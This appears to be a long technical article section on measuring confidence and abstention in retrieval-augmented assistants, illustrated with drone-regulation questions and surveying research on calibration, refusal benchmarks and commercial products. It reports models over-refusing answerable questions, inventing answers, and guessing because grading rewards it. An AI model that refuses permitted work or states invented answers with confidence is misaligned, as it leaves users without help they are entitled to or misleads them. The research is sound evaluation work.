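Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Plain entropy over wordings scored 0.691 and P(True) scored 0.698. The researchers withheld some questions' background passages because models made too few errors when given them, so the result does not show how well the method works with retrieval.

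Semantic entropy also cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. For example, the model wrongly answers "no" to the bystander question every time, so the entropy is 0.

### Ten answers and three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

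Here *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1.

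The risk-coverage curve shows how risk varies with coverage when a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

In this invented example, two signals rate the same ten answers. Answer 5 is the superseded rule on flying over bystanders.

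| Answer | Right? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 98% | 60% |
| 3 | Yes | 97% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 96% | 60% |
| 5 | No | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | Yes | 89% | 60% |
| 7 | Yes | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | No | 87% | 60% |
| 9 | No | 86% | 60% |
| 10 | No | 85% | 60% |

Signal A fills two bins. The top five answers have an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.17. The other five have an average confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.47. Each bin holds half of the answers, so

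ECE = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.32

The 6 right and 4 wrong answers form 6 × 4 = 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of them, because only right answers 6 and 7 rank below a wrong answer, and each ranks below just one. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92.

At a threshold of 96%, Signal A gives 40% coverage and zero risk. Lowering the threshold to 95% includes answer 5 and raises the risk to 20%. The risk then falls to 14% at 70% coverage and reaches 40% when the system answers everything.

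Signal B has a perfect ECE of 0 because it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and 60% of the answers are right. But its AUROC is 0.5, and the assistant can only use it to answer every question, with a risk of 40%, or to answer none. An operator would learn the assistant's overall accuracy from it, but not which answers are more likely to be right.

Risk also depends on the system's overall accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time but assigns random confidence scores has an AUROC of about 0.5, yet its risk is about 5% at any coverage. That is lower than the risk with Signal A at every coverage above 40%.

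The results change if "right" means supported by the retrieved text. Answer 5 then counts as right, Signal A's AUROC rises to 1.0, and its ECE falls to 0.25. A report that gives an AUROC without defining "right" could therefore hide the most dangerous error in the table.

### When abstaining is worth more than guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading is one reason models still guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

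Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One correctly signals uncertainty and never hallucinates. The other is similar but always guesses when unsure, and it scores higher under this grading.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −*k* and an abstention 0. (This *k* has nothing to do with the cut-off in retrieval scores.) If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

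*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is 0 or more, which gives

*p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + 1)

Kalai and colleagues write the same rule in terms of a threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), and propose stating the rule in the prompt. (They pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) The next table shows the rule applied to the ten answers.

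| *k* | Answer if confidence is at least | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 answers, score 6 | 10 answers, score 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 10 answers, score −10 | No answers, score 0 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 answer, score 1 | No answers, score 0 |

With *k* = 4, Signal A leads to the worst result, although it ranks the answers much better than Signal B. All its confidences are above the 80% threshold, so the system gives all four of the wrong answers. If the tester raised the threshold to 96%, the system would give four right answers and score 4. Calibration matters when the formula sets the threshold, but ranking matters more when a tester can choose the threshold from labelled answers. The tester then needs fresh questions to check the choice.

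The value of *k* is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does. If *k* is 99, one wrong answer cancels the points from 99 right ones. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on the application and the users. An organisation that deploys an assistant for one set of safety rules knows both. It should set *k* with the people responsible for safety, before it sees any results. The developer is a poor choice to set *k* because a low value makes the product look more helpful.

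A single value of *k* may not be enough, because errors that make a rule too lax deserve a larger penalty than errors that make it too strict. The threshold formula also assigns no penalty to abstaining, which is reasonable if the operator then reads the regulation. If the operator is likely to guess instead, abstaining should carry a penalty *a*, which lowers the threshold to (*k* − *a*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *a* = 1, the threshold is 60% rather than 80%.

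A tester can check whether a system follows an instruction to answer only when its confidence exceeds a given threshold, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. The tester asks the same questions several times, changing the threshold in the prompt each time. At a threshold of 80%, no more than about 20% of the answers the system gives should be wrong, and it should abstain more often as the threshold rises.

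Developers can also penalize poorly calibrated confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding models only for right answers often makes their calibration worse. They subtract the Brier score from the reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is lowest when the stated confidence is *p*, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward. This training improved both accuracy and calibration.

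### Why older methods falter with retrieval

Many methods for estimating a model's confidence come from research on models that answer without documents. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven of these methods, including semantic entropy, on models that were given retrieved documents. It used two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and three sets of general-knowledge questions.

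They proposed five axioms for how a model's uncertainty about a question should change when it receives retrieved text. For example, suppose a model asked for Manchester United's stadium answers "Wembley Stadium". If it then reads a text that names Old Trafford and gives the same answer, its uncertainty should rise. The table lists all five axioms and what happened to Llama 2's average uncertainty on PopQA, one of the three question sets.

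| Axiom | Answer after retrieval | Retrieved text | Uncertainty should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Supports the answer | Fall | Fell |
| 2 | Same | Contradicts the answer | Rise | Fell |
| 3 | Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | Fell |
| 4 | Changed | Contradicts the new answer, supports the old | Rise | Fell |
| 5 | Same | Unrelated | Stay about the same | Mixed |

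The methods satisfied axioms 1 and 3 largely because uncertainty fell whenever the prompt included documents. For axioms 2 and 4, average uncertainty fell with all seven methods, though some of the changes were not statistically significant. Even deliberately irrelevant documents had this effect. Averaged over all the PopQA questions, Llama 2's semantic entropy was 4.86 without documents, 4.37 with an irrelevant document and 3.19 with a relevant one. (These values come from a different formula, so they are not comparable with the 0.90 in the tower example.)

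A likely explanation is that a passage in the prompt makes repeated answers more similar in wording, whether or not the passage contains the right answer. Low disagreement among a drone assistant's answers may therefore show only that they all came from the same passage.

The results for axiom 5 depended on the model and the questions. With Llama 2, only two methods satisfied it even in part. With Mistral, all seven did on PopQA but not on the other two question sets.

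The axioms concern truth, but they assume that the retrieved text is correct and does not contradict itself. A corpus with superseded rules breaks this assumption. Suppose a model answers from its training that flights over bystanders can be lawful, then changes its answer to "no" after it is given the 2018 text. That text contradicts the first answer and supports the second, so under axiom 3 the model's uncertainty should fall, and a method that satisfied every axiom would make the assistant more confident in the outdated answer.

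Soudani and colleagues also devised a correction, which multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the answers with and without retrieval agree and how well the text supports each one. In the version that worked best, the factor ranges from 0.2, when the answers agree and the text supports both, to 1.2, when they disagree and the text supports neither. Support for the final answer accounts for nine-tenths of this range, so the correction mostly tests grounding.

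This correction raised the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on one question set and by 0.06 and 0.09 on the others. But on the first set, uncertainty still rose in only about a third of the cases covered by axiom 2, no more often than before.

### Stated percentages and irrelevant passages

The confidence percentages that models state have a similar problem. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each given the top three passages from Wikipedia. Average ECE was above 0.4 for every model, and average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68.

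To find the cause, researchers gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, then added two misleading or unhelpful passages. Calibration worsened most when the added passages supported a wrong answer, though stated confidence stayed about the same. When the added passages were irrelevant or only on the same subject, average confidence rose. A drone assistant that retrieves both the American and the European height limits could therefore report high confidence when it should ask where the operator is.

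Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judges whether each passage is useful. On one set of tests, this reduced Llama 3.1's average ECE from 0.41 to 0.27. Under their rules, the model should fall back on parametric knowledge when passages conflict or none helps. That may suit general questions, but for a safety regulation it replaces a visible conflict with an answer the operator cannot check. The assistant should show both passages or abstain. Larger models could behave differently, and the researchers leave open how well the method works on legal text.

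Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *URAG* that irrelevant text can also raise uncertainty. They converted questions to multiple choice and used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single percentage. A program uses questions with known answers to set a threshold, then keeps every option that passes it for each new question. If the new questions resemble the earlier ones, the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty.

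Adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones lowered accuracy and enlarged the sets for most systems on two of three tasks. It changed little on the third task, which the model could already do well without retrieval. These results may differ from those of the other studies because set size depends on the probabilities of fixed options, while the other studies used free-text answers.

Higher accuracy did not always come with lower uncertainty. On a set of health claims, basic retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average set size barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.65.

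### Confidence methods designed for retrieval

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate truth from support explicitly. They argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the retrieved text lacks it. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim is true as

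P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

If a claim has a 0.9 probability of being supported by the passages, and would be true with probability 0.95 if supported and 0.30 if not, its overall probability of being true is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.30), or about 0.89. FRANQ estimates support with a small text-comparison model. For unsupported claims in long answers, it uses the probability that the answering model would write the same words without the passages.

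In another test, half of the retrieved passages contained false facts. Each signal was scored on how well it identified answers to reject, where about 0 equals random rejection and 1 is perfect. FRANQ scored 0.48. The support score alone scored −0.03, because an answer copied from a false passage is fully supported by that passage. The model's probability for the answer without any passages scored 0.41, so most of the useful information came from the model's parametric knowledge.

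That result may not carry over to amended rules. If a model learned the 2018 rule in training and the search returns the 2021 amendment, the amendment conflicts with the model's knowledge just as a false passage would. The method could then lower confidence in the right answer. *ERA* (2026) also measures conflict between parametric knowledge and retrieved evidence, but a conflict alone doesn't show which is out of date.

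A trained predictor can combine such comparisons. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) study questions about images. They record an answer's token probabilities with the full prompt, without the image, without the retrieved text and without either. A small model then predicts whether the answer is correct, meaning that it matches the reference. Its average AUROC was 0.88 when the training and test conditions matched. Results were mixed with a different answering model, so a buyer would need to test the predictor again after a model upgrade.

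Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, give separate signals for retrieval and for the answer. For retrieval, they use conformal prediction to set a score threshold that about 90% of the correct passages should pass. This does not guarantee that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source, although they say it does. For example, if a search returns 10 correct and 90 incorrect passages, and 9 correct and 45 incorrect ones pass, only 9 of the 54 passing passages (17%) are correct.

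The 90% figure also does not hold when the search misses the correct passage, as it often did on two sets of financial questions. Only 76% and 61% of those questions had any passage above the threshold, compared with 91% on a general set. Removing passages below the threshold reduced the consistency of answers from 60% to 50% on one financial set and from 65% to 50% on the other, but raised it from 53% to 60% on a set where the search worked well. A tester should therefore check how often the search finds the right source before relying on such a filter.

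The answer signal concerns whether the passages support the answer. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how much each part of the prompt influences each new token. A classifier learns from the attention on each passage to predict whether a judge model would find the answer consistent. The classifier has an AUROC of 0.77, which the paper's summary describes as a "chance of up to 77%" of detecting inconsistent answers. However, AUROC does not measure the share of inconsistent answers detected.

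A version that also used attention on the question and the instructions reached an AUROC of 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the lower-scoring version, because the higher-scoring one may have learned that answers on certain subjects, such as finance, tend to be wrong. Such a pattern can raise the AUROC without indicating whether the evidence supports a particular answer.

Calibration is also harder to assess when an assistant searches repeatedly before answering. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task, so a tester should report calibration separately for short and long searches.

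### What operators do with the signal

A calibrated confidence percentage prevents an error only if it changes what the operator does. Liu and colleagues cite a human study as evidence that their model's explanations of its confidence are interpretable, but an operator can understand a warning and still ignore it. A direct test would be to give operators the same answers with a high percentage, a low percentage or none, and record how often they open the cited section and how often they act on a wrong answer. If they check equally often in all three cases, better calibration will not make flights safer.

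## Missing evidence: what the system does when retrieval finds nothing or not enough

A drone assistant that lacks the evidence for an answer should abstain. But "I found no answer" can describe several situations, and the operator needs a different response in each. The table lists five, with questions an operator might ask about Part 107.

| Situation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty retrieval: the search returns no passage, or none above the relevance threshold | The operator asks about "a quad by a mast", and no passage scores above the threshold | Report that the search found nothing, and search again with other wording |
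| Related but insufficient text | The operator asks whether a drone may carry gasoline. The search returns section 107.36 but misses 49 CFR 171.8, although the corpus contains it | Give the prohibition, name the missing definition and search for it |
| Answer outside the corpus | The operator asks the same question, but the corpus holds only Part 107 | Give the prohibition and refer the operator to 49 CFR 171.8 |
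| False premise | "What weight of hazardous material may my small drone carry?" Section 107.36 prohibits carrying any | Correct the premise and cite the section |
| No such requirement | "Must I notify the tower's owner?" Part 107 contains no such duty | After checking all of Part 107, state that it sets no such requirement and that other rules might |

If a running system retrieves five passages and none contains the answer, it often can't determine whether the search missed the right passage, the corpus lacks it, or the rule doesn't exist. A tester who knows the corpus can tell these situations apart.

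Empty retrieval is rarer than the other cases, because a vector search always returns the nearest passages unless the developer sets a threshold or a filter. Wang and colleagues' service filters documents by version and scope, so wrong metadata can remove the document needed for a correct answer. The service therefore excludes a document only when confidence in its metadata is high, and relaxes the filters one at a time if too little evidence remains. A check separate from the language model decides whether the filtered passages are sufficient. If they are still insufficient, the service abstains and states what information is missing. All 200 questions in the evaluation had a source document, so the score of 97.7 is weak evidence of how well the service abstains.

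### Why "not found" does not mean "not required"

Suppose the operator asks whether drones must keep a minimum distance from clouds, and the search returns only paragraph (b) of section 107.51, which limits height. The answer "Part 107 has no such requirement" is wrong, because paragraph (d) contains one. "I found no such requirement" is true, but a hurried operator could take it as permission to fly near clouds. It is safer to say that the retrieved text covers only height and that the operator should read the rest of the section before flying.

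As with the earlier question about notice to the tower's owner, a few retrieved passages cannot show that no requirement exists. But Part 107 is short enough for a current model to read in full, so a developer could have the system put all of it in the prompt before the assistant answers that it contains no such requirement. Even then, the answer holds only for the version of Part 107 in the corpus.

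A useful refusal also tells the operator what to do next. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes a prompt for writing model refusals of two or three sentences. Each refusal must acknowledge the question, explain why the retrieved text is insufficient and indicate which other sources would settle the matter, without speculating about the law. A fixed message cannot provide these details. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes a first-aid assistant with a safety gate that replaces unsafe answers with a generic message, and notes that the gate cannot supply a correct answer.

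The evidence often covers only part of a question. An operator might ask how high a drone may fly beside the tower and whether it may carry gasoline, but the search returns only section 107.51, which covers height and not gasoline. The assistant should answer the part about height and abstain on the part about gasoline. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on such questions and observes that earlier tests score one answer per question. A tester should score each part separately, because a single label would not show that an answer gave the correct height limit but invented a rule about gasoline.

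### Correct abstentions, missed abstentions and over-refusals

A system can make two kinds of mistake when it decides whether to answer.

| | Evidence is sufficient | Evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **System answers** | Attempted answer, right or wrong | Missed abstention |
| **System abstains** | Over-refusal | Correct abstention |

The correct-abstention rate is the share of questions with insufficient evidence on which the system abstains. The over-refusal rate is the share of questions with sufficient evidence on which it abstains.

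In this invented example, three assistants answer the same 100 questions. The evidence is sufficient for 80 and insufficient for 20.

| Assistant | Abstains on the 20 | Abstains on the 80 | Correct-abstention rate | Over-refusal rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 12 | 4 | 60% | 5% | 88% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The correct-abstention rate alone makes assistant A look perfect, although it refuses half of the questions it could answer. C has a higher share of right decisions than A even though it never abstains, but this ranking depends on the mix of questions. On a test with 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, C would make the right decision on only 50% and A on 75%.

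Combining the two rates in a balanced score doesn't solve the problem. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, use a score called balanced F1, which gives the two kinds of question equal weight. If *T* is the share of answerable questions the system attempts and *M* is its missed-abstention rate, then

*P* = *T* / (*T* + *M*)

balanced F1 = 2 × *P* × *T* / (*P* + *T*)

Assistant B scores 0.81, while A and C both score 0.67, even though A never answers when evidence is missing and C always does. A safety team would care greatly about this difference, so a report should give both rates.

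The tester has to decide whether "evidence" means the retrieved passages or the whole corpus. If the corpus contains the answer but the search misses it, a test of the language model should count an abstention as correct, because the model never received the answer. A test of the complete system should count the same abstention as an over-refusal caused by the search, because the operator gets no answer even though the corpus contains one.

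To build unanswerable questions, Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, skip the search and give the model only irrelevant passages, or one passage with part of the answer. They chose this method because confirming that an entire corpus lacks an answer would take much more work. The method also makes a wrong label less likely, but it doesn't test how the search behaves when the corpus has no answer.

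### Withholding one of two fire provisions

Chae and colleagues used a similar method on Korean fire regulations. Besides the petitioners' questions, their SearchFireSafety benchmark has 3,395 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote from pairs of provisions, where the first refers to the second for a detail. The researchers removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and 58 that could not be answered even from both.

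One question asks for the definition of "floor area" from the earlier example of the windowless storey. The options include the outermost dimensions of the building, the area enclosed by the centrelines of the walls, and "Cannot be answered with the given information". When the prompt includes both provisions, the correct option is the area enclosed by the centrelines. When the researchers withhold the provision from the Building Act's decree, which contains the definition, the correct option is "Cannot be answered with the given information".

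The table gives the results in per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Both provisions: correct | Both: wrong | Both: abstained | One withheld: abstained | One withheld: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 72.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
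| HyperClovaX-14B | 84.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 43.0 | 57.0 |

With the full text, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B are almost equally accurate. With one provision missing, Qwen3-32B still answers 46% of questions and GPT-4o 28%. A test that always supplied the full text would not reveal this difference. GPT-4o also abstains on 13% of questions when given the full text, but this caution helps keep its wrong responses to 1.3%, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B.

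Some of GPT-4o's answers in the last column, though counted as missed abstentions, are probably true statements about the law that lack grounding. GPT-4o chose the correct option for 66.6% of the questions when given no documents, either from parametric knowledge or by picking the most plausible option.

#### The option to abstain

A multiple-choice test that lists "cannot be answered" as an option signals that abstaining is allowed. An operator's question includes no such option, so models could abstain less often in real use. Chae and colleagues did not compare results with and without the option, so its effect is unknown.

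Their figures suggest that the option to abstain has little effect by itself. When given no documents, GPT-4o had the option but abstained on only 14.9% of questions. With one provision it abstained on 72.1%, but the prompt for that condition also told it to abstain if the context did not contain the answer. The increase could come from the instruction, the incomplete text or both.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) also lets models abstain on every question, but it removes the correct answer from the list of options instead of removing a document. Eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models answer each science question once with the correct answer present and again with a wrong option in its place. If a model abstains both times, it may lack the knowledge to answer. If it chooses the correct answer the first time and a wrong one the second, it has failed to detect that no valid option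 remains. Someone testing a system on regulations can do the same with documents by asking each question once with the necessary provision and once without it.

#### Legal training

Chae and colleagues also gave two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, further training on legal text. Both became more accurate when given no documents and when given both provisions, but they abstained less often when a provision was missing, probably because such training teaches a model more about the law without showing it when to abstain. The result may not hold for other models, since only two from one family were tested. A buyer whose supplier offers a model with specialist training should still repeat the withheld-document test on that model, because better scores with the full text could hide worse abstention.

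### Six kinds of defective text

Retrieved text can be inadequate even when nothing is missing from it. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the text supplied with it to introduce one of six defects. The last column gives an equivalent of each defect for the drone assistant.

| Defect | Example from the benchmark | Drone equivalent |
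|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A "bat" could be an animal or sports equipment | "How high may I fly?", with both American and European rules |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | The 2018 and current texts of section 107.39 |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | The definition of hazardous material is absent |
| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | A question about the permitted weight of hazardous material |
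| Wrong level of detail | A question about a city's average income, with only two salaries in the text | A question about how often the FAA grants waivers, with one waiver in the text |
| Request for opinion or prediction | A question about which painting is more beautiful, with only their dimensions | A question about whether a lawful flight is wise |

Each defect has three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should answer despite the defect. At the other two, it should refuse and give a code for the reason. A refusal counts as correct only if the code matches the defect. This is stricter than counting abstentions, but the reason matters to an operator because someone needs to establish which version is in force when there is a contradiction, or search again when information is missing.

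One set of questions has 1,600 short-answer items with one document each, and the other has 1,506 items with several documents each. Four language models created and checked the alterations, and an item stayed in only if all four approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document set and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document set.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with single documents, at 73.0%, but only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. A regulatory assistant normally receives several passages, so the multi-document scores are more relevant to it. However, the single-document and multi-document test sets come from different source questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

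GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document items it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The answerable items had mild defects, so the model would probably refuse less often with clean text. It gave the right reason for 54.1% of its refusals. Across all models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable items (correlation −0.78).

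Missing information was the easiest defect to identify, and the wrong level of detail was the hardest. Models also tended to report missing information when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. The drone assistant could, for example, tell an operator that it found no height limit when it had found two and needed to ask which country the operator was in.

### What an instruction to abstain achieves

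Models do not always admit gaps in the evidence, even when told to. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from company search logs in six fields, including law, medicine and energy. In 227 cases, the retrieved documents were on the right topic but lacked the evidence for an answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, did best, declining to answer in 42.7% of these cases. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%.

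Some prompts told the model how to handle missing or conflicting evidence. These instructions were associated with much better recognition of conflicts in all 13 models, but the improvement in declining to answer was statistically significant in only two. The researchers did not assign the instructions at random, so differences between the cases could have affected this result. They suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas recognizing a gap requires the model to separate information in the text from what it learned in training.

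Other results suggest that instructions can be very effective. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports an experiment by Setiawan (2026) in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well on small models when evidence was missing, but not when the evidence was misleading. The documents Miao and colleagues used were on topic but insufficient, which may make them more like misleading evidence than missing evidence. Their prompts also contained many other instructions, such as those about format and style, that competed for the model's attention.

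Thakur and colleagues tested a sample of their own questions with RefusalBench's answer prompt, which restricts a model to the supplied text. Nine configurations of six open-weight models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed parametric knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

The strict prompt looks worse here than it would for a regulatory assistant. Each model received one passage, and it was the passage the question came from for only 46% of the answerable questions. A model that follows the prompt has to decline many of the others, and Thakur and colleagues count this as over-refusal because the model might have been able to answer correctly anyway. For safety regulations, declining would usually be right, because the operator could not check an answer based only on what the model learned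 in training. The way to reduce these refusals is to improve the search rather than loosen the prompt.

### Abstaining or denying the premise

DeclineCraft uses documentation for the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers regularly add new items. Its method also suits safety regulations, which change after a corpus is built. Thakur and colleagues had the system search a copy of the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They had a model write 700 questions answerable from this copy and 300 about things that appeared on the wiki later. They checked the later facts against the old copy. They also asked the models the 300 questions without documents and found no evidence that any had learned the new facts in training.

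One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Three models responded differently:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists.
- Qwen3 32B denied the premise. It replied that the item was not recognised in the game, so it "would provide 0 armor points", and gave the value for golden armour in case the user meant that.
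- Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, invented a value of 8.

Only Gemma's response is a correct abstention. Qwen's response concludes that an item doesn't exist because it isn't in the sources. A drone assistant would make the same error if its corpus predated Part 108 and it told an operator that no such rule exists. The operator might then fly without following the new rule.

Some tests use a lenient rule that also counts a denial as an abstention. The table compares the two rules, with the share of unanswerable questions that count as correct abstentions in per cent. The first three rows are averages over 40 configurations of 27 models, most from 2025 and 2026. (A configuration is a model with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, either on or off.)

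| Models and retrieval | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| All models, no retrieval | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| All models, one search | 56.4 | 70.2 |
| All models, repeated searches | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Command A, one search | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5 family, one search | 35.1 | 73.9 |

The Qwen3.5 models look slightly better than Command A under the lenient rule, but under the strict rule they correctly abstain only half as often, because most of their other responses deny that the item exists.

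The measured effect of thinking also depends on the rule. Under the strict rule, turning thinking on without retrieval significantly lowered the correct-abstention rate for 8 of the 13 models where it is optional and raised it for none. Many of their abstentions became denials. Under the lenient rule, the average rate rose slightly. Newer models also abstained more often than older ones under the lenient rule, but not under the strict one.

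Sometimes the assistant should deny a question's premise. If an operator asks about the permitted weight of hazardous material, the assistant should deny that any weight is permitted, because section 107.36 contradicts that premise. In the tests of legal systems described earlier, failing to reject a false premise counted as an error. A test therefore needs both false-premise questions and questions about new rules, because a system that rejects every unfamiliar premise would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The scorer also has to check whether the retrieved text supports the denial.

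#### More searching, fewer abstentions

One search made models much better at recognising that they lacked an answer, but further searches undid part of the gain. In the repeated-search condition, models could request up to two more rounds of search if they judged their passages insufficient. Compared with a single search, allowing these extra rounds significantly lowered the correct-abstention rate in 30 of the 40 configurations. Average accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

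For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked for the types of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that developers added after the wiki copy was made. Without documents, the model invented three types. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searches had turned up a page about the Magma Cube, it answered that this was another name for the Sulfur Cube and listed the Magma Cube's types. Similarly, an assistant that searched repeatedly for the height limit in a new rule could find the limit in an old rule and present it as the answer.

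Longer prompts may be part of the cause. On 11 of the models, retrieving ten passages instead of five in a single search lowered the average abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searches lowered it to 44.9%. Removing the short scenario that began each question, such as riding a horse towards a fence, raised the rate from 50.9% to 57.4% on the ten models tested. Operators describe their circumstances when they ask about a flight, so a test that used questions without this background would probably overstate how often the assistant abstains.

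Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model with such training, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because it was trained to abstain whenever the retrieved text lacked the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from parametric knowledge. Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, had the best balance, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

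### Commercial products and absent answers

A buyer usually gets a complete product and can't control which passages the model reads. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products in August 2026. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so they were comparing their employer's product with two competitors. They published their code, the products' responses and the judges' votes so that others can check the results.

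The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and uploaded the same documents to every product. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to test abstention and asked each one three times, giving 54 trials per product. Any answer counted as a violation, even a true one, because the product could not have got it from the documents.

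The last column of the table shows how often each product declined the other 982 questions, calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Product | Language model | Absent answers: violations | Available answers: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% (9 of 54) | About 10% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 22.2% (12 of 54) | About 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% (53 of 54) | Under 1% |

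The difference between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differ by only one question out of 18, which could be chance. CustomGPT.ai's product also declined about five times as many answerable questions as OpenAI's, so its slightly lower violation rate does not make it the better product. OpenAI also ranks first on the researchers' own score, which applies the penalty rule described earlier with *k* = 4 and counts violations as wrong answers.

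Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem, because Google's product had the highest accuracy over all 1,000 questions, at 96.8%, and 33 of its 53 violations were factually correct. The questions concerned public facts that the model could have learned in training. Parametric knowledge would rarely contain the right answer about a company's private procedures, so answering from it could produce many more false statements, although the study did not test this.

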